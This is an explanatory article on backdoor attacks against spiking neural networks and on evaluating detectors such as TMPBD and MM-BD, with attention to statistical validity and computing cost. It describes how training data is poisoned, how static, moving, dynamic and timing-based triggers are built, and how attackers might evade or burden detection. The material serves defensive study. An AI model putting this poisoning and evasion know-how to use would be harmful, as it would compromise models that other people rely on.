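# Threats to validity in backdoor defence evaluation: scalability, adaptive attackers, imbalanced datasets and false positives

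## Backdoors, spiking networks and what a defence evaluation measures

A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a machine-learning model during training that appears only when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on every other input, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Most backdoor research concerns image classifiers, and many defences for them reach near-perfect scores on small benchmarks. It is easiest to examine how far such scores can be trusted in a younger branch of the field, spiking neural networks, whose units exchange brief pulses as biological neurons do. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) presented a detector, TMPBD, that caught nearly every attacked model in their tests. In *T-Backdoor*, Miah, Vu and Bi (2026) could not reproduce that result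 on a benchmark with 101 classes.

### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually insert a backdoor by poisoning the training data. Suppose a company trains a network to read handwritten digits from 60,000 labelled examples. An attacker with access to the training set takes 6,000 of them, adds a small square (the trigger) to the top left corner of each, and changes their labels to "0" (the target class). Training adjusts the network's weights to fit all the examples, and the easiest way to fit the altered ones is to predict "0" whenever the square is present, whatever the digit.

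Abad, Ersoy and colleagues (2023), in *Sneaky Spikes*, write this as a single objective with two sums:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{j} \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{y}_j)$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a prediction is from its label. The first sum is over clean examples with their true labels, and the second is over triggered examples $\hat{x}_j$ with the attacker's label $\hat{y}_j$. A network with spare capacity can make both sums small at once.

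Clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) describe the result. If the finished network reads 9,900 of 10,000 untouched test digits correctly, its clean accuracy is 99%. If the attacker then stamps the square on the 9,000 test digits that are not zeros, and the network labels 8,910 of them "0", the ASR is also 99%. Including the true zeros would give even a network with no backdoor an ASR of about 10%, because it would correctly label them "0". Li and colleagues exclude such cases when they test repairs. An attacker wants both numbers high, since a drop in clean accuracy might put the buyer off.

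### Spiking neurons

A unit in a conventional network outputs a continuous number. A spiking neuron outputs either nothing or a spike, and it has a memory: an internal state, the membrane potential, that builds up over successive time steps. The standard simplified version is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. In the notation of Li and colleagues, one time step looks like this:

$$H_t = \left(1 - \frac{1}{\tau}\right) V_{t-1} + \frac{X_t + V_{\text{reset}}}{\tau}$$

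$$S_t = 1 \text{ if } H_t \geq V_{\text{threshold}}, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

$$V_t = H_t(1 - S_t) + V_{\text{reset}} S_t$$

In the first line, the input $X_t$ charges the neuron while some of the old potential leaks away at a rate set by the constant $\tau$. In the second, the neuron spikes if the charged potential $H_t$ reaches a threshold. In the third, the potential returns to its resting value after a spike and otherwise carries forward.

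With $\tau = 2$, a resting value of 0 and a threshold of 1, a steady input of 1.5 raises the potential to 0.75 at the first step and 1.125 at the second, where the neuron fires and resets to 0. A steady input of 0.9 raises the potential to 0.45, then 0.675, then about 0.79. The potential keeps approaching 0.9, the level at which the leak balances the input, so it never reaches the threshold and the neuron never fires.

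In the hidden layers, $X_t$ is the weighted sum of the spikes arriving from the previous layer. At the output, each class has one or more neurons, and the network predicts the class with the highest firing rate, which is the number of spikes divided by the number of time steps $T$. A neuron whose membrane potential stays near 0.95 for the whole recording and one whose potential stays at 0.1 both have a firing rate of zero, so TMPBD uses the membrane potential to tell them apart.

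Standard training by backpropagation requires a useful derivative, and the all-or-nothing spike has none. Programmers instead use a surrogate gradient, which is the derivative of a smooth function that stands in for the step function during training. Spiking networks therefore train in much the same way as conventional ones, and Li and colleagues give this as the reason poisoning works on both.

### Event recordings and the four benchmarks

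Spiking networks suit the output of event cameras. An ordinary camera reads out all its pixels at a fixed rate, typically 30 times a second, whether or not anything has moved. *A Low Power, Fully Event-Based Gesture Recognition System* (Amir, Taba and colleagues) explains that each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal only when it detects a change in brightness. According to *CIFAR10-DVS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017), the logarithm of brightness must change by more than a set threshold, so pixels respond to relative change. A motionless scene under steady light therefore produces almost no signals. Each signal, or event, is a tuple $(t, x, y, p)$: the time, the two pixel coordinates, and the polarity, which is ON for brighter and OFF for darker.

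Before training, software usually cuts this stream into time windows and turns each window into a frame. *BIDL*, a framework for spiking networks, gives every frame two grids, one for ON events and one for OFF, with zeros wherever no event fell. The experimenter chooses the number of frames. *Efficient Processing of Spatio-Temporal Data Streams With Spiking Neural Networks* splits a recording of 1.3 seconds into 48 frames of about 27 milliseconds, while Abad and colleagues use 16 frames and Miah and colleagues mostly 10. At 16 frames, two polarities and 128 × 128 pixels, one recording holds 524,288 values, about 170 times as many as a small colour image from CIFAR-10, so a defence that has to search the space of possible inputs has a much larger space to search.

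Nearly all the evidence comes from four datasets. The class and recording counts below are from the papers that introduced the datasets, and the networks and clean accuracies are from Abad and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Content | Classes | Recordings | Usual network | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 70,000 | 1 convolutional and 1 fully connected layer | 99.4% |
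| DVS128-Gesture | Hand and arm gestures | 11 | 1,342 | 5 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, voting layer | 92.5% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | Pictures of animals and vehicles | 10 | 10,000 | 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, voting layer | 68.3% |
| N-Caltech101 | Pictures of objects | 101 | 8,709 | 5 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers, voting layer | 75.5% |

(A voting layer lets several output neurons per class decide together.)

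Only DVS128-Gesture shows real movement: 29 people performed the gestures in front of the camera under three kinds of lighting. The other three datasets are recordings of still pictures on a monitor. Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues recorded N-MNIST and N-Caltech101 by rotating the sensor in three movements of 100 milliseconds each (*Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, 2015). CIFAR10-DVS was recorded by moving the picture instead. *Is Neuromorphic MNIST neuromorphic?* (2018) examines whether the timing in such recordings carries any information that the original picture lacked. If it carries little, a defence that does well on them has barely been tested on data in which timing matters. *SE-SNN*, a 2026 paper on a new spiking architecture, still tests on CIFAR10-DVS.

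Class sizes also vary widely. CIFAR10-DVS has exactly 1,000 recordings per class, while N-Caltech101 ranges from 31 for inline skates to 800 for aeroplanes. Reported totals sometimes differ between papers. Abad and colleagues count 1,464 gesture samples, and for N-Caltech101 they list 8,709 training samples plus 823 for testing, although the original paper gives 8,709 as the size of the whole collection. Networks vary too. Miah and colleagues use a deeper one, SEW ResNet-18, for N-Caltech101. Two results on N-Caltech101 may therefore come from different splits and different models.

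### Triggers for event data

A pixel in a frame can hold only four values: no event, ON, OFF, or both. An attacker therefore has far fewer colours to work with than in a photograph, but can change the trigger from frame to frame. Abad and colleagues tested four trigger designs.

The static trigger is a square with the same position and polarity in every frame, copied directly from the earliest image backdoors. On N-MNIST, a square covering 1% of the picture could be enough. CIFAR10-DVS and DVS128-Gesture needed about 10%, and at that size the ASR reached up to 100%. The moving trigger shifts the same square two pixels per frame, so that it looks more like something the camera might have recorded. For the smart trigger, the attacker divides the picture into a grid, counts the polarity changes in each cell over many recordings, and puts the square in the busiest cell with the polarity least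 common there. Choosing the position and polarity this way requires plenty of data, and it failed on the small gesture dataset.

The dynamic trigger has no fixed shape. A second spiking network, an autoencoder, generates a faint perturbation for each clean recording, different in every frame. The attacker trains the autoencoder together with the classifier. The parameter $\gamma$ caps the strength of the perturbation, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight clean examples get relative to triggered ones. The ASR was 100% on N-MNIST at every setting and at least 95% on DVS128-Gesture, except where $\alpha$ gave the backdoor very little weight. Whether people could see the trigger depended on $\gamma$. When 25 people tried to pick the altered image from a set with three clean ones, only one (4%) succeeded at $\gamma = 0.01$, fewer than guessing would give, but 96% succeeded at $\gamma = 0.1$.

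Li and colleagues later tested TMPBD against the static, moving and dynamic triggers. They left out the smart trigger because it did not reach an ASR of 100% on every dataset, so their results cover only attacks that did. Newer attacks have moved away from added patterns. *BadSNN* (2026) plants its backdoor through the settings of the spiking neurons, and Miah and colleagues' triggers only speed up, delay or reorder the frames.

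### What a defence can do, and how the image defences fared

Backdoor defences do different jobs. A model detector inspects a finished network and classifies it as backdoored or clean. A sample detector checks individual inputs, either during use or while someone is cleaning a training set. A repair method changes the network so that the trigger stops working, and it succeeds if the ASR is low and clean accuracy is intact. Good results in one job do not transfer to the others. For example, a detector of triggered inputs may not help a buyer decide whether to accept a system before switching it on.

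No defences made for spiking networks existed when Abad and colleagues did their work, so they adapted four from the image domain. The first, Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), is a model detector that stimulates neurons and looks for any that push the output unusually strongly towards one class. Their version flagged clean models as compromised and named the wrong target class on attacked models. They suspect it failed because ABS relies on the "turning points" of ReLU, the activation function of conventional networks, which spiking networks lack. Li and colleagues' own version classified every model as clean, including the attacked ones. These opposite failures suggest that each test measured the adaptation at least as much as the idea behind ABS.

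STRIP is a sample detector that blends an incoming recording with others and measures the entropy, or spread, of the resulting predictions. A trigger should keep the prediction fixed on the target class, so entropy should be low. In tests by Abad and colleagues, entropy was low for all recordings, around 0.01 compared with about 1 for ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Clean and triggered recordings either had overlapping entropies, or the clean ones had the lower entropy. Miah and colleagues, however, found that STRIP caught almost every static trigger when the threshold was set to reject 1% of clean recordings, though it could not reliably catch their own timing-based triggers. The two groups used the same network designs for N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS but different numbers of frames, and it is unclear which difference in set-up explains the conflicting results. Whatever the cause, the claim that STRIP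 fails on event data is too broad.

Spectral signatures, the third method, searches the training set for statistical outliers, deletes them and retrains. It removed legitimate recordings, left poisoned ones behind, and changed the ASR by less than half a percentage point on every dataset.

Fine-pruning did better. This repair method removes neurons that may hold the backdoor, then trains the network a little more on clean data. Pruning alone damaged clean accuracy and left the ASR high. Adding the extra training often lowered the ASR sharply, and extra training without pruning could lower it about as much, although moving triggers tended to keep working. Miah and colleagues tested 63 combinations of timing-based trigger, repair method and dataset in a larger trial. The ASR stayed above 90% in 47 combinations, and the researchers count only 7 as meaningful repairs.

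### Two rates for a detector

A model detector's true positive rate is the share of backdoored models it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean models it flags. Either rate can be misleading without the other. Neural Cleanse, another image-domain detector, works out the smallest trigger that would send inputs to each class and flags a class whose trigger is suspiciously small. When Li and colleagues adapted it to N-Caltech101, it flagged every attacked model, a true positive rate of 100%, but it also flagged every clean model and named the same class each time. Their test had three groups of attacked models for each group of clean ones, so a detector that flags everything would be right 75% of the time.

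The sample size also depends on whether a defence classifies inputs or networks. STRIP can be scored on thousands of recordings using a single network, but a model detector needs a newly trained network for each data point. Li and colleagues trained ten for each combination of dataset and condition, so one changed verdict moves a rate by ten percentage points.

### Who attacks and who defends

A threat model states what the attacker and the defender can each do. In Abad and colleagues' threat model, a client has a dataset but lacks the hardware to train on it, so they hire a cloud service, which is the attacker. The client still has data and can test the returned model on held-out examples.

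Li and colleagues put the defender in a weaker position. The model provider is the suspected attacker and controls the data, labels, architecture and training procedure. The user can freely inspect the finished weights, but has no training data or clean model for comparison, and does not know whether an attack took place or which class it targets. Detection must work without any real recordings, though the user may gather a small set of unlabelled examples for repair. The attack is all-to-one, meaning that any triggered input is assigned to the same target class, and the attacker adds the trigger digitally instead of placing an object in front of a camera.

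This is a realistic position for anyone who takes a model from a public repository, and it means the user can measure neither clean accuracy nor ASR. Researchers can measure both in the laboratory because they planted the backdoor themselves and know the right answer. The user has only the detector's verdict and the published rates to judge how far to trust it.

### Threats to validity

A threat to validity is a reason why a measured result, even a correct one, may not support the claim drawn from it. If a detector flags all thirty attacked models in a test, the result covers only those models, triggers and datasets, but a user relies on the detector to check a different model, supplied by a stranger. Orchard and colleagues made a related point about benchmarks in general, that a score of 100% gives only a lower bound on an algorithm's accuracy because a better algorithm would score the same.

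Li and colleagues discuss several threats to the validity of their results, and four of them matter most for detecting backdoored spiking networks. The first is scalability. A method that works on small networks with ten or eleven classes may become too slow, or fail to distinguish attacked models from clean ones, on deeper networks with more classes. The second is adaptive attackers, because a provider who knows the test can train a backdoored model to pass it. The third is imbalanced datasets, which can mislead a detector because a clean model trained on far more examples of one class may be biased towards that class much as a backdoored model is biased towards its target. The fourth is false positives, or alarms on clean models, which can make a detector useless to people who mostly download clean models, even if its true positive rate is excellent.

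## How a maximum-margin detector decides that a model is backdoored

TMPBD adapts a test that *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced for conventional image classifiers. Both detectors inspect a trained network without using any real inputs. For each class, they search for an artificial input that makes the network as confident as possible in that class, and record the margin between that class's score and the next highest. If the largest margin is an outlier, they flag the model as backdoored and name the corresponding class as the attacker's target.

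### Why a backdoor inflates confidence in one class

A conventional classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The margin of a class on a given input is its logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. If an image gets logits of 9 for "cat", 6 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", the margin is 3 for "cat", −3 for "dog" and −8 for "ship". The maximum margin of a class is the largest margin it can have on any permitted input.

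Wang and colleagues argue that a backdoor raises the target class's maximum margin because triggers are so uniform. The ordinary features of a class vary widely. Birds, for example, belong to many species, and photographs of them differ in angle, distance and lighting. A trigger is nearly the same in every poisoned example, and it has to outweigh whatever real features the image contains. Training on many copies of one pattern overfits the network to it, which widens the margin by raising the target's logit and suppressing the logits of the other classes.

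An experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, shows this suppression. The researchers compared a clean network with one that had a single-pixel trigger aimed at "deer", searching in each case for an input that maximised the "deer" logit alone. The other logits were markedly lower in the attacked network, although the search objective did not include lowering them.

A short calculation for a linear classifier shows where the extra margin comes from. Suppose each logit is a weighted sum of the input, and training has given every example a margin of at least $\tau$ for its label. Take a clean image $x_s$ from class $s$, and a poisoned copy $x_s + v$ that carries the trigger $v$ and the target label $t$. Then:

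$$g_s(x_s) - g_t(x_s) \geq \tau$$

$$g_t(x_s + v) - g_s(x_s + v) \geq \tau$$

Adding the two lines cancels $x_s$ and leaves:

$$g_t(v) - g_s(v) \geq 2\tau$$

The trigger has to overcome a lead of $\tau$ for the true class $s$ and then give the target a lead of $\tau$, so on its own it must add at least $2\tau$ to the target's lead over $s$. The case for MM-BD still rests on experiments, because this bound is not enough to prove that the detector works. It applies to the target's full margin only if the attacker poisoned images from every other class, and it does not limit the margins of the other classes, whose natural features might give them $2\tau$ or more.

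In the simplest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained small networks on points in a plane, with three classes of 500 points each. Ten poisoned points were enough to give the target class an abnormally large maximum margin, and 100 made this more obvious. A test on CIFAR-10 varied the strength of a clean-label attack, in which the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. As the amount of poison rose, the attack success rate went from 11% to 65%, 88% and 94%, and MM-BD detected 1, 6, 8 and 10 out of ten models, respectively. This pattern is expected if overfitting causes the abnormal margin.

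A weak backdoor can therefore go undetected. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, point out that the target class's statistic has two components, one from the trigger and one from the class's own natural features, while every other class has only the natural component. If the attacker used very little poison, the trigger's component may be too small to notice. If another class has unusually distinctive features, its margin may rival the target's, so that the target no longer stands out.

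### The search for a maximum margin

No formula gives the maximum margin of a deep network, so MM-BD estimates it by gradient ascent:

1. Start with an image of random pixel values between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the direction in which a small change to the pixels would raise the chosen class's margin fastest.
3. Move the pixels a small step that way, and bring any that leave the permitted range back to its edge.
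4. Repeat until the margin changes by less than one part in 100,000 between steps.
5. Run the whole search from 30 random starting images and keep the largest margin.

The network's weights stay fixed throughout. The detector repeats the procedure for every class, which yields one number per class.

MM-BD's main advantage over Neural Cleanse is that its final image does not have to resemble a photograph or the attacker's trigger, whereas Neural Cleanse has to assume something about how a trigger alters an image. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, with 30 models per attack, Neural Cleanse caught 93% to 97% of backdoors whose trigger was a small noisy patch, but only 37% of those that changed one pixel in images from every class except the target. MM-BD caught 77% to 100% in each of ten attack settings. The researchers counted a success only if the detector also named the right target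 class.

Maximising the logit alone would be simpler, but it would cause false alarms. In a clean network trained on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, an input that maximised the logit for "plunger" gave "drumstick" a similarly high logit, presumably because the objects look alike, so the margin for "plunger" was small. Many classes have small margins because another class scores similarly on the same input, and any class without such a neighbour then looks like an outlier. Maximising the margin directly steers the input away from features that two classes share, and most classes then reach a reasonably large margin.

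Gradient ascent climbs to the nearest peak, which may not be the highest, so each result is a lower bound on the true maximum margin. The detector may miss a backdoor if the search stops early for the target class, and it may mistake a class of a clean model for a target if the search happens to do much better for that class than for the others.

### From margins to a p-value

The search produces one margin for each of the $K$ classes. The detector then applies a test from an earlier detector, described in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019). The test measures how surprising the largest margin, $r_{\max}$, would be if the model were clean.

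The detector sets $r_{\max}$ aside and fits a Gamma distribution to the remaining $K - 1$ margins. The Gamma family consists of curves over the positive numbers with a longer tail on the right, and two parameters fix the shape and scale. Nothing in the theory of neural networks singles it out: Xiang and colleagues note that an exponential or inverse Gaussian distribution could also serve. Let $H_0(r)$ be the share of the fitted distribution that lies below $r$. If all $K$ margins were independent draws from this distribution, the chance that every one fell below $r_{\max}$ would be $H_0(r_{\max})^K$. The chance that at least one reached $r_{\max}$ is therefore:

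$$p = 1 - H_0(r_{\max})^K$$

The detector flags the model if $p$ is below 0.05. A p-value of 0.03 means that, if the fitted distribution is right, a clean model would produce a largest margin at least this extreme 3% of the time. This is different from a 3% chance that the model is clean.

The exponent accounts for the number of classes, since the largest of 101 ordinary values tends to be higher than the largest of ten. The table shows the effect. Its middle column gives the p-value when the largest margin is at the 99.5th percentile of the fitted distribution, and its right-hand column gives the percentile the largest margin must pass before the detector flags the model.

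| Classes | p-value at the 99.5th percentile | Percentile needed for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (CIFAR10-DVS) | 0.049 | 99.49 |
| 11 (DVS128-Gesture) | 0.054 | 99.53 |
| 101 (N-Caltech101) | 0.40 | 99.95 |

The same relative position that just triggers an alarm with ten classes is unremarkable with 101. The difference is smaller when measured by the margin itself. If the fitted Gamma distribution has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the largest margin must exceed about 3.2 with 11 classes and about 3.6 with 101 to trigger an alarm. A target class with a margin of 5 would stand out in both cases.

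Published versions of the formula differ in the exponent. Li and colleagues use $K$ for TMPBD, as does *L-RED* (2020), another detector for conventional networks, but Wang and colleagues use $K - 1$. At the 99.5th percentile with ten classes, using $K - 1$ instead of $K$ lowers the p-value from 0.049 to 0.044, so the choice matters only in borderline cases.

The small number of values behind the fit matters more. The detector fits nine margins on CIFAR10-DVS, ten on DVS128-Gesture and 100 on N-Caltech101. Ten values give very little information about where the 99.5th percentile lies, so the result depends heavily on the assumed Gamma shape and the estimated spread. A standard deviation estimated from ten values is typically off by about a quarter. In the example above, estimating 0.3 instead of 0.4 would lower the 11-class alarm level from 3.2 to about 2.9, and estimating 0.5 would raise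 it to about 3.5. Sampling error alone can therefore move the alarm level about as far as the change from 11 classes to 101 does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for CIFAR-10, where they also had only nine values. *CSO-LLM* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a related detector for language models, uses the p-value only when there are enough classes, for example at least five, and otherwise compares the largest margin with a fixed threshold.

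In an attacked model, the largest margin has to be left out of the fit, because the target class's huge margin would stretch the fitted distribution and no longer stand out. In a clean model, however, the largest margin is an ordinary value, and leaving it out makes the distribution look narrower and lower than it is. Xiang and colleagues account for this. Their detector compares pairs of classes, so it leaves out several suspicious values, then fits a distribution conditional on lying below the smallest of them. The descriptions of MM-BD and TMPBD mention only a plain fit to the smaller margins.

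Suppose the margins of a clean model follow an exponential distribution, and the detector fits an exponential curve to all but the largest margin. A threshold of 0.05 would then flag about 16% of clean models with ten classes and about 7% with 101 classes. Real margins need not follow this distribution, but the example shows why a threshold of 0.05 does not guarantee a false positive rate of 5%.

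### Membrane potential in place of logits

A spiking network has no logits, so when Li and colleagues adapted MM-BD as a baseline, they directly used the nearest equivalent, the firing rate of each output class. Firing rates are a crude measure of confidence because, over 16 time steps, a neuron can have only 17 different rates, none above 1. If the search finds, for each of several classes, an input that makes that class fire at every step while the others stay silent, those classes tie at a margin of 1 and none of them can stand out.

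Firing rates also miss everything that happens below the threshold. With the settings of the earlier example, a neuron with a steady input of 0.9 and one with an input of 0.3 both stay silent, but over ten time steps their membrane potentials average 0.81 and 0.27. TMPBD uses this average, which Li and colleagues call the temporal membrane potential, or TMP. For class $c$ and input $x$ it is:

$$\text{TMP}_c(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t} \hat{V}_{c,t}(x)$$

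Here $\hat{V}_{c,t}$ is the potential at time $t$ in the last spiking layer. If several neurons vote for a class, the detector averages over them too. The maximum margin of class $c$ becomes:

$$r_c = \max_x \left[ \text{TMP}_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} \text{TMP}_k(x) \right]$$

The Gamma fit, the p-value and the 0.05 threshold then work as before.

To show that a backdoor leaves a trace in the membrane potential, Li and colleagues compared a clean gesture network with one that had a static trigger aimed at class 0, running both on test recordings without the trigger. The average firing rates of the two networks hardly differed. However, the membrane potential of class 0 was clearly higher in the backdoored network, while in the clean one it was indistinguishable from that of the other classes. The backdoor had biased the network towards its target even on clean inputs, though too weakly to produce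 extra spikes. The comparison covers only one attack on one dataset. A user without recordings could not repeat it, which is why the detector needs synthetic inputs.

The researchers also tried using the highest potential reached at any time step instead of the average. On DVS128-Gesture, the peak gave the right verdict for 80% of clean models, 90% of those with static triggers and 100% of those with dynamic triggers, compared with 90%, 100% and 100% for the average. If each condition had ten models, as in the main experiment, the average was right for two more models out of thirty. The p-values were also further from the threshold with the average, which is somewhat better evidence for it than the counts.

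TMP and the firing rate can rank neurons differently. Li and colleagues treat the threshold as the upper limit of the potential, which is consistent with measuring the potential after each reset. If so, a neuron with a steady input of 1.5 alternates between 0.75 and 0. It fires at every second step but averages only 0.375, less than half the average of the silent neuron with an input of 0.9. The class with the highest TMP is therefore not always the class that the network would predict. TMP could still reveal a backdoor, but this difference weakens the analogy with logits, and therefore the argument that what holds for MM-BD should also hold for TMPBD.

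The theory behind the search also carries over to spiking networks less well than Li and colleagues suggest. They argue that gradient ascent will reliably reach a local maximum because TMP is bounded and Lipschitz, meaning that a small change in the input can cause only a proportionately small change in the output. But a bounded function need not be Lipschitz. In a spiking network, a tiny change in the input can push a hidden neuron over its threshold, and the extra spike makes the potential of later neurons jump. The surrogate gradients that guide the search are also only approximations. Whether the search works on a given network therefore has to be tested. TMPBD runs it from three random starts for 5,000 steps, whereas MM-BD used 30 starts on much smaller inputs.

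### The 2025 test and its baselines

Li and colleagues tested TMPBD on DVS128-Gesture, CIFAR10-DVS and N-Caltech101. They used ten models per condition, for a total of 30 clean models and 90 with static, moving or dynamic triggers. Each of the ten attacked models in a group had a different target class. The static trigger covered 10% of the picture, the attacker poisoned 10% of the training set, and every attack had a success rate of 100%. These backdoors were strong, so they should be the easiest to find according to the overfitting account.

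The experiment compared TMPBD with four adapted detectors. Neural Cleanse and ABS received 50 real samples per class, and the others received none. Neuron simulation uses only the first step of ABS. It flags a model if stimulation finds any suspicious neuron, without reconstructing a trigger to confirm the finding. The adapted MM-BD used firing rates, again with three starts and up to 5,000 steps. The table gives the number of correct verdicts out of ten, in the order clean, static, moving, dynamic.

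| Detector | DVS128-Gesture | CIFAR10-DVS | N-Caltech101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMPBD | 9, 10, 10, 10 | 8, 10, 10, 10 | 9, 9, 9, 10 |
| Neural Cleanse | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 10, 0, 10 | 0, 10, 10, 10 |
| ABS | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Neuron simulation | 10, 1, 5, 5 | 6, 9, 5, 10 | 6, 8, 0, 5 |
| Adapted MM-BD | 10, 0, 8, 1 | 10, 0, 3, 0 | 8, 2, 7, 5 |

TMPBD caught 88 of the 90 attacked models and wrongly flagged 4 of the 30 clean ones. The adapted MM-BD caught 26 and wrongly flagged 2. This is the most informative comparison in the table because the two detectors share the same basic method and search settings and differ mainly in how they measure confidence. TMPBD uses membrane potential instead of firing rates, which made a large difference on these networks.

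Outperforming the other baselines is weaker evidence of TMPBD's merits, because they barely function on event data. Neural Cleanse's verdicts depended on the dataset and hardly at all on the model. According to the paper's text, it flagged class 2 for every CIFAR10-DVS model, but the results table shows it classifying all ten models with moving triggers as clean, so one of the two must be wrong. ABS found many suspicious neurons but could not reconstruct a trigger to confirm any of them. Li and colleagues suggest that the added time dimension makes the space of possible triggers too large for both methods.

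Identifying the target class is a harder test than flagging a model as backdoored, and it helps to show whether the model was flagged for the right reason. Neuron simulation flagged 48 attacked models but identified the right class in only 3. The adapted MM-BD identified it in 8 of the 26 it flagged. All of these detections counted as correct, but most pointed to a class unrelated to the attack. TMPBD identified the right class in 86 of the 90 attacked models. The models had between 10 and 101 classes, so guessing could not produce this result, and the maximum margin must have located the backdoor in these 86 models.

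The weakest results were on N-Caltech101. TMPBD flagged nine of the ten models with static triggers and nine of the ten with moving triggers. It identified the correct target class in all nine flagged models with static triggers, but in only seven of those with moving triggers. Wang and colleagues counted a detection by MM-BD only if the class was right. Under that rule, TMPBD's score for moving triggers is 70%.

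The abstract of the TMPBD paper reports 100% accuracy in both detecting attacks and identifying the target, but only for dynamic triggers, and the table supports this. The list of contributions claims 100% accuracy in identifying the target for "various backdoor attacks", but the N-Caltech101 results contradict this.

### What ten models can establish

A score of ten out of ten does not show that a detector is right every time. Suppose its true rate of success is 80%. It would still get ten models in a row right about 11% of the time, since $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$. An exact 95% confidence interval contains all the true rates that remain reasonably compatible with the result. For ten successes out of ten, the lower end is the rate $q$ at which such a run would occur 2.5% of the time:

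$$q^{10} = 0.025 \quad \Rightarrow \quad q \approx 0.69$$

| Correct verdicts out of 10 | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 69% to 100% |
| 9 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 8 | 44% to 97% |
| 7 | 35% to 93% |

A detector that raises no false alarms on ten clean models may still have a false positive rate as high as 31%. Some baselines classified all ten clean gesture models as clean and TMPBD classified nine, but this difference is too small to show that those baselines are better on clean models. Ten models are enough to show a large difference. On static triggers in DVS128-Gesture, TMPBD detected all ten backdoored models and the adapted MM-BD detected none, and the intervals for their detection rates (69% to 100% and 0% to 31%) are far apart.

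Pooling the groups narrows the intervals to 92% to 99.7% for detection (88 of 90 attacked models caught) and 4% to 31% for false alarms (4 of 30 clean models flagged). These intervals treat all the models as independent draws with one common rate, which is doubtful when the datasets and triggers differ. Li and colleagues also trained the clean models with ten different random seeds but used seed 42 for the other random processes, so the attacked models in a group differ mainly in their target class. The results are therefore weak evidence of how much detection would vary if someone repeated the same attack from different random starting weights.

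Testing more models would narrow the interval, but a detector would need 72 successes in a row to raise its lower end to 95%. Even a very narrow interval applies only to models made in the same way. Miah and colleagues used a deeper network for N-Caltech101 and a different set of triggers, and there TMPBD caught none of the attacks.

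## How computing cost grows with classes, time steps and model size

Li and colleagues discuss TMPBD's scalability only in terms of computing cost, and they report a single measurement. On an RTX 5090, a high-end consumer graphics card, TMPBD took 14 minutes 30 seconds to inspect a classifier for the 11 gestures of DVS128-Gesture. Training that classifier took 18 minutes 45 seconds and much more graphics memory. Li and colleagues conclude that scalability is not an obstacle, noting that TMPBD searches each class independently, so up to 11 searches could run at once. They also tested TMPBD on N-Caltech101, which has 101 classes, but do not report how long detection took.

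Searching the classes in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total computation. The measured time is about 79 seconds per class, so 11 graphics cards searching one class each would finish in about that time. They would still use 14.5 minutes of computing time in total, and a user who rents them pays for all of it. A single card can run several searches at once only if it has idle processors and free memory. Li and colleagues chose their search settings partly to fit the card's memory, so searches for all 11 classes may not fit at once.

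### The cost of one scan

The total work is a product of four factors:

$$\text{cost} = K \times R \times S \times c$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $R$ the number of starting points per class, $S$ the number of optimisation steps, and $c$ the computing time for one forward and backward pass. The forward pass computes the margin for the current synthetic input, and the backward pass computes how to change that input to raise the margin. On DVS128-Gesture, which has 11 classes, TMPBD used 3 starting points per class and 5,000 steps, giving 11 × 3 × 5,000 = 165,000 forward-backward passes at about 5 milliseconds each.

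More time steps and a larger network both increase $c$. A conventional network processes an image once, but a spiking network processes one frame per time step and carries its membrane potentials forward. A recording with $T$ frames therefore takes about $T$ times the arithmetic of a single frame. The backward pass goes through the same steps in reverse. The arithmetic per frame grows with frame size and with the network's depth and width, so doubling both the number of time steps and the work per frame roughly quadruples the arithmetic in each pass. Running time may grow by less if the smaller job left part of the graphics card idle.

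Memory use grows with the number of time steps, the number of neurons and the number of inputs processed at once, because the software has to store the state of every neuron at every time step for the backward pass. The memory needed for the weights doesn't depend on the number of time steps, and extra classes need little extra memory if the search handles them one after another. A user who runs out of memory can also process the starting points one at a time, which takes longer.

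The model provider chooses the number of time steps. Miah and colleagues tested their timing-based attacks with 5, 10 and 20 steps, and the success rate stayed close to 100% except with the delay trigger on CIFAR10-DVS, where it fell to 76% at 20 steps. By the formula, scanning a network with 20 steps takes about four times as much computation as scanning one with 5, so a malicious provider could increase the computation needed for scanning with little harm to the attack.

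### From 11 classes to 1,000

Only the time in the table's first row was measured. The times for more classes are calculated from it, assuming the starting points, steps and time per pass stay fixed.

| Classes | Passes | Time on one card |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 165,000 | 14.5 minutes (measured) |
| 101 | 1,515,000 | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 1,000 | 15,000,000 | 22 hours |

Eleven cards would cut the 22 hours to about two. But a network that distinguishes 1,000 classes would normally be larger than the gesture network, so each pass would take more computation. Using MM-BD's 30 starting points instead of 3 could also multiply the 22 hours by ten, to about nine days on one card.

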